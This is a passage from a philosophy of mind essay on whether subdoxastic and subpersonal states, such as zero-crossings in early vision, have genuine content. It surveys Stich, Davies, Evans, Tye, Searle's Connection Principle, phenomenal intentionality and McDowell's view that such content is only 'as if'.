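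The same contrast applies to grammar. Suppose a linguist believes that if English has a certain rule, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken if she comes to believe that English has the rule, but not if her language system merely stores it. Stich allows that such states may have some inferential links to beliefs. A state that represents a dot as displaced by five seconds of arc on one retina may lead, perhaps by inference, to a belief about depth. But it leads to few other beliefs, and probably no belief can produce it. Someone could come to believe, from an instrument or a trustworthy friend, that the dot is displaced, but this would not put her visual system into the corresponding state.

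### What Stich says about content

Stich uses access and integration to distinguish beliefs from subdoxastic states, not as conditions on content. In the example of the displaced dot, he takes the belief and the subdoxastic state to represent the same thing, and he argues that they are different states because they differ in these two respects.

On his account, saying that a state represents that *p* means that it resembles the belief that *p* in some interesting way, which may be in its usual causes, some of the inferences it enters into, or its other effects. He sets no minimum degree of resemblance, and how much is enough depends on the purposes of whoever is describing the system. A zero-crossing could therefore represent that the light changes steeply at a certain point simply because that change would also be a usual cause of the belief that it does.

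Stich's notion of content is looser than Bermúdez's. Bermúdez offers conditions that a state either meets or fails, while Stich makes content partly relative to an investigator's interests. Someone who wants content to be a plain fact about the state may find this close to as-if content. But on Stich's account, inaccessible states are no worse off in this respect than accessible ones that resemble the belief equally well.

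A dispute with Gilbert Harman shows why Stich thought it important to separate belief from representation. Harman had argued in 1973 that perception involves inference starting at the retina, and that inference is a relation among beliefs. He concluded that stimulations of the retina are beliefs. But what does the perceiver believe when light strikes her retina? She can hardly believe that her retinal nerve is responding in a certain way, since most people know nothing about their retinal nerves. Harman answered that the stimulations are non-linguistic representations that might be impossible to put into words.

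Stich removes the mystery by giving up the principle that only beliefs can take part in inference. "We can assign quite ordinary contents to subdoxastic states" without implying that the perceiver believes those contents. His requirement on belief thus makes it easier to attribute content to inaccessible states. The objection "but she has no idea that the light changes there" is a good reason to deny that she believes it, but Stich can accept this and still hold that her visual system represents it.

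### When access and integration come apart

Stich suspected that the two marks of belief are connected, but he did not explain how. Smithies (2019), in a blog post also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, asks which mark matters when a state has only one. He starts from a difference in norms. A person who believes both *p* and not-*p* is irrational, but nobody is irrational merely because her language system represents a principle of syntax that she disbelieves.

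In Smithies's first case, a person is disposed to judge that *p* whenever she considers the question, and believes that if *p*, then Chomsky is mistaken, but is not disposed to infer that Chomsky is mistaken. She seems irrational, which suggests that she does believe *p*. In his second case, a person makes the inference but is not disposed to judge that *p*. Smithies thinks that she is also irrational, because she draws a conclusion from something she would not accept if she considered it, and he infers that her representation of *p* is not a belief. He concludes that a belief's content must be accessible to consciousness as the content of a judgement, and that inferential integration can't replace this accessibility.

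The second case is less convincing than the first. Someone who puts integration first could say that this person believes *p* but fails to recognise it, as people sometimes do with beliefs that embarrass them. Her irrationality would then lie in the conflict between what she believes and what she is willing to judge. Both descriptions fit, so the case does not show that access is the more important mark.

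Even if Smithies is right, his requirement applies only to belief. He says that a creature without consciousness could have mental representations, although it could not reason or have beliefs.

### Davies on tacit knowledge

Martin Davies thought that both of Stich's marks depend on whether the subject has conceptualised the content. He was mainly interested in tacit knowledge, the kind that linguists attribute to speakers who cannot state the rules of their language. For example, English speakers do not take "he" to be Bill in "He thinks Bill is a nice guy", but they can in "The woman he married thinks Bill is a nice guy". Chomsky explains this difference by principles that speakers know unconsciously, though few speakers have the concepts a linguist would use to state them.

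Skidelsky (2007), in *La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico*, sets out the case that Davies made in 1989. He agreed with Stich that beliefs and subdoxastic states both have content and both have a place in causal explanations. But he gave three reasons for doubting that access to consciousness, as we ordinarily understand it, divides them:

- There are unconscious beliefs. Someone who excludes these by appealing to a blocking mechanism must also show that no such mechanism hides the rules of grammar.
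- A person may regularly infer *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" without being able to state the general rule, yet her commitment to the rule does not seem subdoxastic.
- Some aspect of conscious experience, perhaps a twinge, might depend systematically on the content of a subdoxastic state. This would not make the twinge a candidate for belief.

Davies therefore refined the notion of access so that a content is accessible if being in the state enables the subject to have thoughts with that content, which requires her to have the relevant concepts. He also explained inferential integration in terms of concepts. Because beliefs are built from concepts, they must meet Evans's Generality Constraint, but beliefs and subdoxastic states taken together do not meet it. Suppose someone believes that her kettle is hot while her visual system registers a zero-crossing at a certain point. She may be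 unable to think of anything as a zero-crossing, and her visual system has no state that represents the point as hot. The elements of the two states cannot be recombined because they belong to different systems.

A subdoxastic system might allow recombination among its own states, but Davies thought that this would be an accident of its design, whereas recombination is part of what it is to have a thought. His position fits well with Bermúdez's, since it uses non-conceptual content to describe the same states that Bermúdez wants to credit with content.

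### Does any of these marks draw a principled line?

Skidelsky argues that none of them does. She shares the intuition that beliefs differ from the states of early vision, and she accepts that access and integration are inadequate by themselves, but she is not persuaded by most of Davies's reasons. For example, the fact that a conscious twinge would not be a belief proves little, because experiences often fail to produce beliefs, as visual illusions show.

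She also uses Mark Richard's 1994 arguments against inferential integration. Someone may believe that if Twain is asleep there will be trouble, and that Clemens is asleep, without inferring that there will be trouble, even though Twain is Clemens. Both states are beliefs, but their contents do not match in the way the inference needs. A stored rule of grammar might fail to combine with a linguist's beliefs for the same reason. This would undermine Stich's example about Chomsky, which assumes that the stored rule and the believed rule have the same content. It also connects Stich's argument with the dispute over the state and content views. If the contents of subdoxastic states differ in kind from those of beliefs, that difference might explain why subdoxastic states are isolated from beliefs.

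Richard also imagined a causal mechanism that takes a person from a subdoxastic state to an unrelated belief. Whenever her language system registered a sentence with a certain structure, she would come to believe that Finland had invaded Canada. If such a mechanism counts as carrying out an inference, subdoxastic states could in principle lead to any belief. This is a good objection to defining subdoxastic states partly by their isolation. It is a weaker objection to Stich's claim that these states in fact have few inferential connections, because as far as anyone knows, human beings have no such mechanism.

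Skidelsky mainly criticizes Davies's appeal to concepts. If non-conceptual content is what makes a state subdoxastic, every state with such content should be subdoxastic. But many philosophers, including Davies, think that perceptual experiences have non-conceptual content, and nobody would classify the experience of seeing a chair with the early processing that leads to it. A defender could reply that Davies only meant to separate beliefs from states of information processing, not to classify experiences. Skidelsky answers that non-conceptual content would still not be enough to make a state subdoxastic.

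She is right about that, but her objection affects only half of Davies's proposal. Conceptual content might still distinguish beliefs from experiences and subdoxastic states, even if the latter two both lack it. Something else would then have to distinguish experiences from subdoxastic states, and consciousness is the obvious choice.

Skidelsky suggests using the distinction between personal and subpersonal states instead, which separates unconscious beliefs and experiences from the states of early vision. But that distinction needs a criterion too. If the criterion is integration, it resembles Stich's second mark, and Skidelsky herself expects the older criteria to survive in a modified form.

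The failure to find a principled line is mainly a problem for philosophers who think that content ends where belief ends, because they, unlike Bermúdez, have to draw that line.

### Evans's condition on experience

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans sets an access requirement for conscious experience. Perception, memory and testimony put a person into what he calls informational states. As Bermúdez and Macpherson quote him, such a state is a conscious experience only if it "serves as the input to a thinking, concept-applying and reasoning system". The person's thoughts, plans and deliberations must depend systematically on the information. Evans says that the person receives the information, "rather than some part of his brain", only if this condition is met. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Evans holds that non-conceptual information is unconscious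 until it reaches this system.

Evans sets a different condition for content, which he illustrates mainly with the direction of a sound. An auditory state carries spatial information in a loose sense if it belongs to a range of states that vary systematically with where sounds come from. To have spatial content *for the organism*, the state must also be connected with behaviour in space, as when a rat swims towards the place where it hears a sound. The rat needs no concepts for this. Evans thinks evolution could have produced organisms with such connections long before it produced any conscious subject, which would make no sense if content required a reasoning system.

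A zero-crossing clearly has content in the loose sense. It is less clear whether it has content in the strict sense, because it affects behaviour only through all the later stages of vision. If it lacks strict content, that is because its connection with behaviour is too indirect, not because the perceiver can't reason with it.

### The reply of 1998

Bermúdez and Macpherson accept that some informational states are not experiences, but they think Evans gets the direction of explanation wrong. His example is blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can make above-chance guesses about things they say they cannot see. On Evans's account, these people do not experience the visual information because it does not reach their reasoning. Bermúdez and Macpherson find it more natural to say that the information does not reach these people's reasoning because these people do not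 experience it.

Blindsight alone does not decide between these explanations, because both predict that experience and reasoning will fail together. So does the hypothesis that the injury damages each of them separately. Evans has to show that nothing can be an experience without providing input to a system that applies concepts, and even a perfect correlation between experience and reasoning in human patients would not establish this for creatures that have no concepts.

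Evans also appealed to intuition, claiming that our ordinary concept of experience requires a subject who has thoughts. Bermúdez and Macpherson reply that, if anything, we ordinarily regard thinking and feeling as separable. They add that a creature without concepts may still think in a modest sense, by working out how to satisfy its desires given what it perceives. Experience could therefore require thought in this sense without requiring concepts, and Evans has given no good reason why it should require conceptual thought.

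Bermúdez and Macpherson's alternative connects experience with action. They begin from Robert Van Gulick's observation that conscious representations are "semantically transparent", meaning that we readily grasp what they represent and can apply it widely. They think that this understanding depends on concepts, but that a more primitive organisation of experience makes it possible. Perception presents things in relation to the perceiver. Someone reaching for a cup sees how far away it is, but not in centimetres or inches, and she can act on what she sees without knowing the measurement. Her own hand also differs visually from other things, because it can take up only a limited range of angles in her field of view, while a ball can roll away until it looks like a speck.

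Bermúdez and Macpherson propose that a perceptual state is an experience only if it presents information in a form that can help initiate and control action. This replaces Evans's requirement that the state be accessible to reasoning with one that an animal without concepts could meet. They concede that the condition may not be sufficient. Sleepwalkers find their way around furniture, apparently without being conscious of it, so their perceptual states seem to guide action without being experiences. Bermúdez and Macpherson suggest that experiences must also be integrated over time with the rest of the subject's mental life, but they only sketch how this would work.

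Bermúdez accepts a kind of access requirement on experience and also attributes content to states that fail it. These two positions are consistent.

### Tye's poised states

Michael Tye's theory in *Ten Problems of Consciousness* (1995) also makes experience depend on a state's relation to the rest of the mind. Tye holds that the felt character of an experience consists in content that must be both non-conceptual and "poised", meaning that it stands ready to affect the subject's beliefs and desires directly, whether or not it actually does. A woman absorbed in a book may form no belief about the pressure of her shoe, but she could form one at once if she attended to it and had the necessary concepts.

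For Tye, poised content belongs to the final outputs of sensory processing. States that register changes of light early in vision contribute to beliefs only through further processing, so they are not poised and there is nothing it is like to be in them. Tye still allows that they have content. His theory requires content to be poised because he thinks some states have non-conceptual content without being experiences, so content alone is not enough to explain consciousness.

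One could also raise the 1998 objection against Tye, by asking whether a state is conscious because it is poised or poised because it is conscious. He can answer that neither comes first, since being a conscious experience just is having the right kind of poised content. A zero-crossing could have content whether or not he is right about this, although the question matters greatly for theories of consciousness.

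### Which requirements contradict Bermúdez?

Two philosophers do place their requirements on content itself. John Searle holds that a state has genuine mental content only if it could in principle become conscious. John McDowell treats content below the level of the person as merely "as if" content, which is more a restriction on what can literally have content than a demand for access. The last column of the table covers only whether subpersonal states can have content, and leaves out Evans and Bermúdez's further disagreement about experience in creatures without concepts.

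| Author | What the author demands | Status at stake | Contradicts Bermúdez on subpersonal content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stich | Access to consciousness, including report, and wide use in inference | Belief | No |
| Davies | The subject can think the content, using her own concepts | Belief and other thoughts | No |
| Smithies | The content can become conscious in a judgement | Belief | No |
| Evans | Input to a reasoning system that applies concepts | Experience | No |
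| Bermúdez and Macpherson | Information in a form that can feed into action | Experience | No |
| Tye | Readiness to affect beliefs and desires directly | Experience | No |
| Searle | The state could become conscious | Content | Yes |
| McDowell | The state belongs to the whole person or animal | Literal content | Yes |

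## Must a state with content be able to become conscious?

John Searle argues that it must, because he thinks only consciousness can settle how a state represents its object. His Connection Principle says that an unconscious state has genuine content only if it is accessible to consciousness in principle. He presented it to cognitive scientists in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990), which drew many published commentaries, and argued for it again in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). Stich had used access to consciousness as a mark of belief, but Searle makes it a condition for having content at all. If he is right, zero-crossings represent nothing, because they can't become conscious.

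His argument does not establish this, but it raises the problem of what makes a state represent something in one way rather than another, which Bermúdez's conditions leave open.

### The argument

Searle writes of "intentionality", the property of being about something, which for present purposes is the same as having content. In the 1992 version his argument has seven steps:

1. Intrinsic intentionality differs from as-if intentionality, and only the intrinsic kind is genuinely mental.
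2. Unconscious beliefs and desires have intrinsic intentionality.
3. Every state with intrinsic intentionality has an aspectual shape, which means that it represents its object under some aspects and not others.
4. No facts about behaviour or neurophysiology, described as such, constitute an aspectual shape.
5. While a mental state is unconscious, it consists entirely of neurophysiological facts.
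6. An unconscious state can therefore have an aspectual shape only as a possible conscious thought or experience.
7. What exists in the brain in the meantime is a capacity to cause conscious thoughts.

Water flowing downhill has only as-if intentionality. We can say that it tries to reach the bottom and looks for the easiest route, but Searle thinks that if we took this literally, everything would be mental. But we speak literally when we say that a man in dreamless sleep believes Denver is the capital of Colorado.

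Searle explains aspectual shape with the example of a man who wants a glass of water but not a glass of H₂O. Water and H₂O are the same stuff, so anything the man does to get one also gets him the other, and his behaviour does not show which he wants. Asking him doesn't help, because we would still have to establish what he means by "water" and "H₂O". Searle thinks that facts about the man's neurons don't show which he wants by themselves either. Even if a perfect brain scanner let us tell that he wanted water, we would be inferring this from a law that connected his neurons with his desires.

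The sleeping man's belief has an aspectual shape, but nothing in his head has one while he sleeps. Searle solves this puzzle by treating the belief as a disposition. When we call a liquid "bleach", we ascribe to it a causal power that it has even in the bottle. When we say that the sleeper believes something about Denver, we likewise ascribe to his brain the power to cause a conscious thought with that content. Searle calls states with such a power "shallow unconscious" and states that are inaccessible even in principle "deep unconscious". He concludes that no deep unconscious state has intentionality.

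### From the reflex to the zero-crossing

A driver on a bumpy road can keep looking at the traffic because her eyes constantly move to compensate for the bouncing of her head. She may seem to be unconsciously following a rule to move her eyes by an amount equal and opposite to each movement of her head. The system even learns, since it adjusts when someone puts on magnifying spectacles.

Searle says that no such rule is at work. When her head moves, fluid in the semicircular canals of the inner ear triggers nerve signals that travel through the brain stem and cerebellum to the muscles that move the eyes. He thinks this mechanism, the vestibulo-ocular reflex, has no more intentionality than a plant whose leaves turn because it secretes a hormone. We can add that its function is to keep the retinal image stable, but he thinks this only picks out an effect that matters to us.

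Searle's remarks on other visual processing suggest what he would say about zero-crossings. In *The Explanation of Cognition* (1997), he criticises Marr's approach using the example of his dog Ludwig, who catches tennis balls as they bounce off a wall. As Searle describes it, a Marr-style account implies that Ludwig unconsciously does a great deal of mathematics. Searle objects that Ludwig could never become aware of the rules involved and lacks the concepts used to state them. For visual illusions that psychologists explain by unconscious inference, he recommends saying only that we consciously see one line as farther away and larger, and leaving the rest to neurophysiology. So he would presumably say that the perceiver sees the edge of the door frame, that neurons cause her to see it, and that nothing in between has content.

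The appeal to Ludwig's missing concepts can't be used against Bermúdez, since whether content requires the matching concepts is part of the dispute. Searle's examples also don't establish his conclusion, because they are mostly of rules, and a zero-crossing is not a rule. The visual system could apply Marr and Hildreth's filter without representing its formula, just as a planet does not represent the law of gravitation, and the filter's output might still represent a change of light. Likewise, the reflex could involve no rule but still contain a signal that represents how fast the head is turning. Searle points out that a process can relate mental contents to each other without having any content itself. To exclude unconscious *states* with content, he needs the argument from aspectual shape.

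### Could structure and use fix an aspect?

The claim that third-person facts never fix an aspect is less plausible when we consider how thoughts are built than when we consider only outward behaviour. Someone who wants H₂O under that description is in a state with a part for hydrogen, and she can use that part in other thoughts, for example to infer that the glass contains hydrogen. Someone who wants water may not be able to do this. A defender of the language of thought, the hypothesis that thinking uses internal symbols with a sentence-like structure, will say that the two desires differ in their symbols and in what the thinker can do with them, both of which are third-person facts.

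Early vision might allow a similar distinction. One process could find the steepest place in the row of eight pixels by comparing the steps between neighbours, and another by locating the change of sign. Both would give the same answer, but an investigator could tell them apart by examining how they work. One could object that they differ only in how they calculate, not in how they represent. But if one later process used the sizes of the steps and another used only the signs, the difference would also affect what the rest of the system could do with the result.

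Searle replies that any such structure can be interpreted in more than one way. He makes the point about zombies, creatures that behave as we do but are never conscious. Ned Block had objected that if a zombie could have intentional states, the Connection Principle must be false. Searle answers with W. V. Quine's argument that the facts about a speaker's verbal behaviour fit several incompatible translations. A zombie's word "rabbit" could mean a rabbit or a stage in a rabbit's life. Searle concludes that there is no fact about which the zombie means, so its states have no aspectual shape and no intentionality.

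Anyone who attributes content to early vision faces a real difficulty, because the computation alone does not determine whether a zero-crossing represents a change of light, the cause of that change in the scene, or the end of a surface. Woodward argues that no theory that explains content by a state's role within the cognitive system gives our states determinate content. He thinks that adding causal relations to the outside world creates a different problem, because the theory then predicts contents that don't match those the states have.

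Still, a state can have content that is not perfectly determinate. If a fault in the receptors produces a crossing under uniform light, the crossing is incorrect on all three interpretations, so we can say that an error has occurred without deciding exactly what the crossing represents. Searle would have to show that partial determinacy is not enough for content, and Quine's argument does not show this.

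It is also unclear how consciousness would make content determinate. Searle says that our own words have determinate meanings and that this presupposes consciousness, but he does not explain what about consciously thinking of a rabbit rules out rabbit stages. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?* (1994), complain that he has no positive account of the connection. As they see it, he relies on being unable to think of anything else that could distinguish genuine intentionality from the as-if kind, and has not said why relative humidity or the time of day could not do so.

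The brain scanner supports Searle less than it seems to. If we must infer a desire from a description of neurons, the description leaves the desire out, but the neurons may still be all that makes the desire what it is. Similarly, a list of the positions and speeds of a puddle's molecules doesn't mention that the puddle is liquid, but the molecules still make it liquid. Searle even accepts that neurophysiological facts are causally sufficient for all mental facts. He insists that he is not making a point about knowledge, but Jürgen Schröder, in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle* (1995), suspects that the argument confuses what exists with what we can know.

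### What does "in principle" mean?

Searle cannot require that the subject be able to bring the state to consciousness, because repression or brain damage might prevent her from doing so. He imagines that everyone who wants water has the same configuration of neurons, but that some of these people can never become conscious of the desire, although nothing is wrong with them and they seek water like everyone else. This looks like a counterexample to the Connection Principle. Searle answers that their desire is accessible in principle, because the same configuration causes conscious desires in others, and something must be preventing it from doing so in them.

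Block turned this answer against Searle in his 1990 commentary. In some dialects of English, speakers pronounce a hard *g* in "finger" but not in "singer". If you teach them a new verb, "to bling", meaning to look under tables, they will call someone who does so a "blinger" and pronounce it like "singer". So they have not merely memorised a list, and they may be unconsciously applying a rule about words derived from verbs. Now imagine a species whose members have the same brain state when they apply the rule, but are conscious of applying it. By Searle's reasoning, these speakers too are only suffering from a blockage, and their rule is accessible in principle. We could make the same argument about zero-crossings.

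Searle could reply that the imaginary species does not exist, whereas conscious desires for water do. But then whether my brain state has content would depend on whether anybody else is conscious of a state like it. If one person were born who could introspect her zero-crossings, everyone else's would acquire content too. Searle could also deny that the two species' states are the same, since only the imaginary species' states cause consciousness. But by the same reasoning, people who can never become conscious of wanting water would not share our state either.

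Fodor and Lepore approach the same problem by asking what exactly has to be possible. We can easily imagine a pill that makes all our grammatical processing conscious, and linguists have no reason to deny that such a pill could exist, so the mere possibility of consciousness does not threaten them. Nor does it help Searle to require only that some state *with the same content* could be conscious. Linguists consciously think about the rules they attribute to speakers, and Ellen Hildreth can consciously think that the light changes steeply at a certain point on her retina, so her zero-crossings would meet that requirement too.

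To exclude them, Searle seems to need the claim that *this very state* could have been conscious. Fodor and Lepore doubt that this is true even of ordinary unconscious states. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, you can guess its first letter and number of syllables better than chance. On one explanation, your representation of the word has a raised level of excitation that is still below the threshold for consciousness. Once it crosses the threshold, it has very different effects. If a mental state's kind depends on its effects, then the tip-of-the-tongue state may be one that could not have been conscious. Fodor and Lepore compare it with a whisper, which could have the same content as a shout but perhaps could not have *been* a shout.

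Fodor and Lepore admit that this is a technical objection. I say "perhaps" because they do not claim to know when two possible events are the same event.

Searle also has a reply, because the last step of his argument requires only that the unconscious state can *cause* a conscious one. The tip-of-the-tongue state can do that even if it could never have been conscious itself.

But a zero-crossing also helps to cause the perceiver's conscious experience of an edge. Searle would answer that the conscious state must have the same aspectual shape as the unconscious one, and that the experience of a door frame does not present anything about changes in a filtered image. This comparison assumes that the zero-crossing has an aspectual shape, which he denies. González-Castán (1999), in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*, gives a simpler reason for doubting that the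 capacity to cause a conscious experience is enough, which is that a seed can produce a tree but nobody would call it an unconscious tree.

### Unconscious states at work

In his main objection, González-Castán asks why the sleeping man's belief about Denver is mental, if it is only neurophysiology while he sleeps, when the processes that regulate his heartbeat are not. He compares Searle's use of "unconscious" to "false" in "false diamond". A false diamond is not a kind of diamond, and an unconscious mental state, as Searle describes it, seems not to be mental while it is unconscious. Searle had already replied to Fodor and Lepore that talk of unconscious mental states is talk about the causal powers of the brain. This reply makes his position consistent but weakens his claim that the sleeper's belief has intrinsic content during sleep.

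The difficulty is greater when an unconscious state is causing behaviour. Searle describes a man who is told under hypnosis to crawl on the floor. After the trance he does so, and explains that he may have lost his watch there. Searle accepts that the man's real reason is an unconscious intention to obey. If that intention has its aspectual shape only because it could cause some conscious thought, it is hard to see how its content explains why he is crawling now. Prata (2022) argues in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente* that unconscious mental causation is incompatible with Searle's denial that objective phenomena have aspectual shape.

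Searle can say that the neurons move the man's limbs and could also produce the conscious thought. But they would have moved his limbs in the same way without that second capacity. Someone who wants the content of the intention to explain the crawling therefore has a reason to look for that content in what the state already does, as Bermúdez does for subpersonal states.

### Does only one kind of content depend on consciousness?

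Searle says that an aspectual shape "must matter to the agent". If this is part of what he means by the term, zero-crossings have no aspectual shape, since it makes no difference to the perceiver whether her visual system registers a peak in one quantity or a change of sign in another. But the argument is then about how things are *for a subject*, which leaves open whether a state could have a correctness condition without presenting anything to anyone. Stalnaker, for example, takes contents to be sets of possible worlds, which do not distinguish water from H₂O.

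One could accept Davies's view that subdoxastic states have content too, and add that only the content of beliefs and experiences requires a connection with consciousness. This would preserve much of what makes Searle's example of the man who wants water persuasive, without contradicting Bermúdez.

Searle would reject the compromise because he thinks a correctness condition without consciousness exists only relative to an observer. He holds that even the heart has no function apart from our interests. It pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, and we call pumping its function because we care about staying alive. If he is right, a fault in the receptors is an error only by our standards, and the teleological theory of content fails.

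The teleological theorist can answer that evolution selected hearts for pumping blood and not for making a thumping noise, and that this would be true even if nobody cared about it. Searle can reply that this history explains why hearts are common but does not create a genuine standard of correctness. But that dispute is about functions, and the argument from aspectual shape does not support his side of it.

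Some reasons for doubting subpersonal content do not depend on Searle's principle. Ludwig and Munroe (2020), in *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*, argue that a genuine inference needs a subject who takes the premises to support the conclusion, and that stages of vision are not such subjects. They accept that theorists can define a technical notion of representation for these stages, but think it retains little of the ordinary notion. Their argument is stronger against inference than against representation, because a zero-crossing could misrepresent the light even if nobody infers anything from it.

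### Phenomenal intentionality

The phenomenal intentionality theory is a more developed view of how content depends on consciousness. It holds that content originates in phenomenal consciousness, or what it is like to be in a mental state. Its best-known defenders include Terence Horgan, Uriah Kriegel, Angela Mendelovici and David Pitt. On this view, what it is like to see a red ball already presents the ball as being a certain way, and the experience needs no further causal relation to have content.

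Searle starts from unconscious states and asks what could give them an aspect, whereas phenomenal intentionality theorists start from conscious states, which they regard as the clearest examples of content. They can then disagree about other states. Bourget (2010) argues in *Consciousness is underived intentionality* that all underived intentional states are phenomenal states. This leaves room for unconscious states whose content derives from conscious ones, roughly as a written word has a meaning because people have given it one. The stronger version of the theory says that all intentionality is phenomenal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* names Pitt, Katalin Farkas and Mendelovici as defenders of versions of this view, and notes that relatively few philosophers hold it.

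A defender of the theory has three options for a zero-crossing. She can deny that it has content, but then she must explain why describing it as correct or incorrect is so useful in vision science. The other two options both derive its content from conscious states. If the content derives from the experiences that the crossing helps to cause, she faces Searle's problem of saying which causes count. If it derives from the way scientists interpret the crossing, it is hard to distinguish from as-if content, which is how McDowell regards all content below the level of the person.

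Or she can say that the crossing is conscious but the perceiver doesn't know it. Block had already asked Searle how he could rule out this extravagant-sounding possibility. If part of the mind is isolated from the processes responsible for reasoning and report, a person's failure to report an experience there is poor evidence that none occurs. Nor is it good evidence that one does, so this option gives us no positive reason to attribute content to zero-crossings.

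Critics usually begin with unconscious states. The Brains Blog's *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023) calls the theory a nonstarter as a general account, "for the obvious reason that much intentionality is unconscious". This objection is not decisive against those who allow unconscious states to have derived content, but it does challenge them to explain the derivation. One can also accept that content involves a point of view but deny that a point of view requires consciousness. *Consciousness and the first person* (2007) makes this objection to Searle and traces his argument to a Cartesian assumption that subjectivity implies consciousness.

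Woodward presses the best argument for phenomenal intentionality, which is that causal relations and functional roles do not by themselves produce determinate content. Kriegel thinks that some versions of the thesis that content depends on consciousness are even compatible with a naturalistic approach. If conscious experience does supply determinacy, there is a good case for treating its content as special. But a theory of early vision needs a zero-crossing to represent something wrongly when the receptors are faulty, not to distinguish a rabbit from a stage in the life of a rabbit. A defender of phenomenal intentionality has yet to show that this kind of error requires consciousness.

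## Is talk of content below the level of the person only a manner of speaking?

Vision scientists often say that one stage of processing informs the next about an edge. John McDowell thinks this talk is metaphorical but that science can't do without it. In *The Content of Perceptual Experience* (1994, reprinted in Noe and Thompson's 2002 anthology *Vision and Mind*), he argues that literal content belongs to whole animals, because it concerns how the world is for them. The processing inside an animal explains how it can perceive its surroundings but does not constitute perceiving. On this view, a zero-crossing has only as-if content.

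McDowell agrees that as-if content is useful. But it is hard to say what such content lacks, since scientists use it to predict what people will see and when they will get things wrong.

### What the frog's eye tells the frog

McDowell was replying to Dennett, who suggested that parts of the brain pass contents to one another and that some of these contents reach a system that controls speech. On Dennett's proposal, a person is conscious of the contents that she could report in this way. The brain already has contents, and access to the speech system determines which of them are conscious. McDowell denies that the brain has any such contents.

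McDowell argues from the example of frogs, which make no reports. A famous 1959 paper is titled "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain". Michael Arbib preferred to speak of what the eye tells *the frog*, and Dennett agreed, because the biologist's subject is the life of frogs. McDowell thinks the original title was not wrong. In the theory, the eye sends signals to another part of the frog, such as the part that controls its movements, and nothing explains how the message gets from there to the frog. McDowell finds it ludicrous to reply that the frog has access to some of its internal messages, because a frog that sees a bug has access to its surroundings, not to its own interior. He thinks the same is true of us.

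We can say metaphorically that one part of the frog "tells" another that something is moving, or that the environment "tells" the frog this by making it apparent to an animal with eyes of that kind. McDowell holds that only the metaphor about the environment rests on a literal truth about content, namely that the frog becomes informed of something.

What the frog becomes informed of depends on how it lives and on its equipment. Its visual system does very little processing and reacts to any small moving speck, so McDowell concludes that the frog learns at best that something bug-like is at a certain place, and not, as casual observation suggests, that a bug is there. This is good enough for a frog, since the specks around it are usually bugs. A discovery about the frog's insides has therefore changed what we should say about the frog. McDowell accepts this but insists that we are still giving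 two accounts, one of the animal and one of its parts.

### Why the machinery has no content of its own

McDowell takes from Dennett the idea that the brain is a syntactic engine, not a semantic one. The brain's operations depend on the structure of its states, not on what they mean. The eye converts light into nerve signals, and all later processing operates on those signals. McDowell says that such a system knows nothing about surfaces in the world, or even about the light. An animal is a semantic engine because it becomes informed that things are a certain way, which we can make sense of given that it lives competently in its environment.

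He is not trying to discredit vision science. We could not understand how a frog catches anything if we found only a uniform jelly inside it, and nobody knows how to explain what the frog's internal machinery contributes without describing it as if it interpreted signs. Physiology also limits what we can say, as the discovery about specks shows. But describing the machinery this way answers the *enabling* question of what makes it possible for the frog to see, not the *constitutive* question of what its seeing consists in. Similarly, a violinist needs a working heart to play, but playing the violin does not consist in having a heartbeat.

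The distinction helps resolve an old disagreement between Marr and the psychologist James Gibson. Gibson denied that perceiving is processing information and said that animals pick information up. Marr thought Gibson had badly underestimated how hard it is to extract information from light. On McDowell's reading, they could both be right, because Gibson was describing what perceiving is for an animal and Marr was describing the machinery.

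However, even if a frog's internal processing had literal content, the frog's seeing might not consist in that processing. So Bermúdez could accept everything McDowell says about enabling and constitutive questions and still hold that zero-crossings represent changes of light. To rule this out, McDowell relies on the claim that the visual system understands nothing. But Bermúdez never said that it understands its states. His conditions concern what a state does and whether it can be wrong, and a state might meet them without meaning anything *to* the system it belongs to.

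Like the visual system, the frog is a physical mechanism. Its tongue moves when certain nerves fire, whatever the firing means. McDowell still credits the frog with content because of how it lives, so he cannot deny the visual system content just because it is a mechanism. Zero-crossings also have a place in a perceiver's life, since she relies on them to get through doors. McDowell needs a reason why that life gives content to her and not to her parts. The natural reason is that content must be content for someone, but Bermúdez denies this, and the point about syntactic engines does not establish it.

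### Why this is not Searle's view

Searle also speaks of as-if content, but he requires that a state with genuine content be able to become conscious. McDowell requires a subject for whom the world is a certain way, and the frog meets this requirement. McDowell does not ask whether the frog is conscious, or whether its brain could produce a conscious thought with the same aspectual shape, before saying that it is in touch with its environment.

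The two also disagree about brains. Searle remarked that we are all brains in vats, the vat being the skull. McDowell answers that our *brains* are in vats, and that this is why we must not identify ourselves with them. If a scientist made an isolated brain go through the same motions as a thinking person's brain, McDowell would not take that alone as a reason to suppose that a mind was there. He allows that a brain which once had a body might be different, because of its memories. Searle has no such reason for doubt, because he locates the content of unconscious states in the brain's power to cause conscious ones.

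If someone could introspect her zero-crossings, they would be candidates for genuine content by Searle's standard. McDowell has no reason to agree, because he doesn't think perception gets its content from access to one's own interior. The objections to Searle's phrase "in principle" therefore do not affect McDowell.

### Does scientific practice support a literal reading?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that treating subpersonal content as merely "as if" conflicts with the practice of cognitive scientists, and also with philosophical analyses by Tyler Burge (1986), Frances Egan (1992) and Bermúdez (1995). In *Individualism and Psychology*, Burge argues that Marr's theory of vision identifies visual states partly by the features of the physical world that normally cause them. He imagines that the same bodily state is normally caused by small shadows in one environment and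 by thin cracks in another. By the theory's standards, he thinks, the state represents shadows in the first environment and cracks in the second, although nothing inside the perceiver differs. If he is right, the theory classifies visual states partly by their content.

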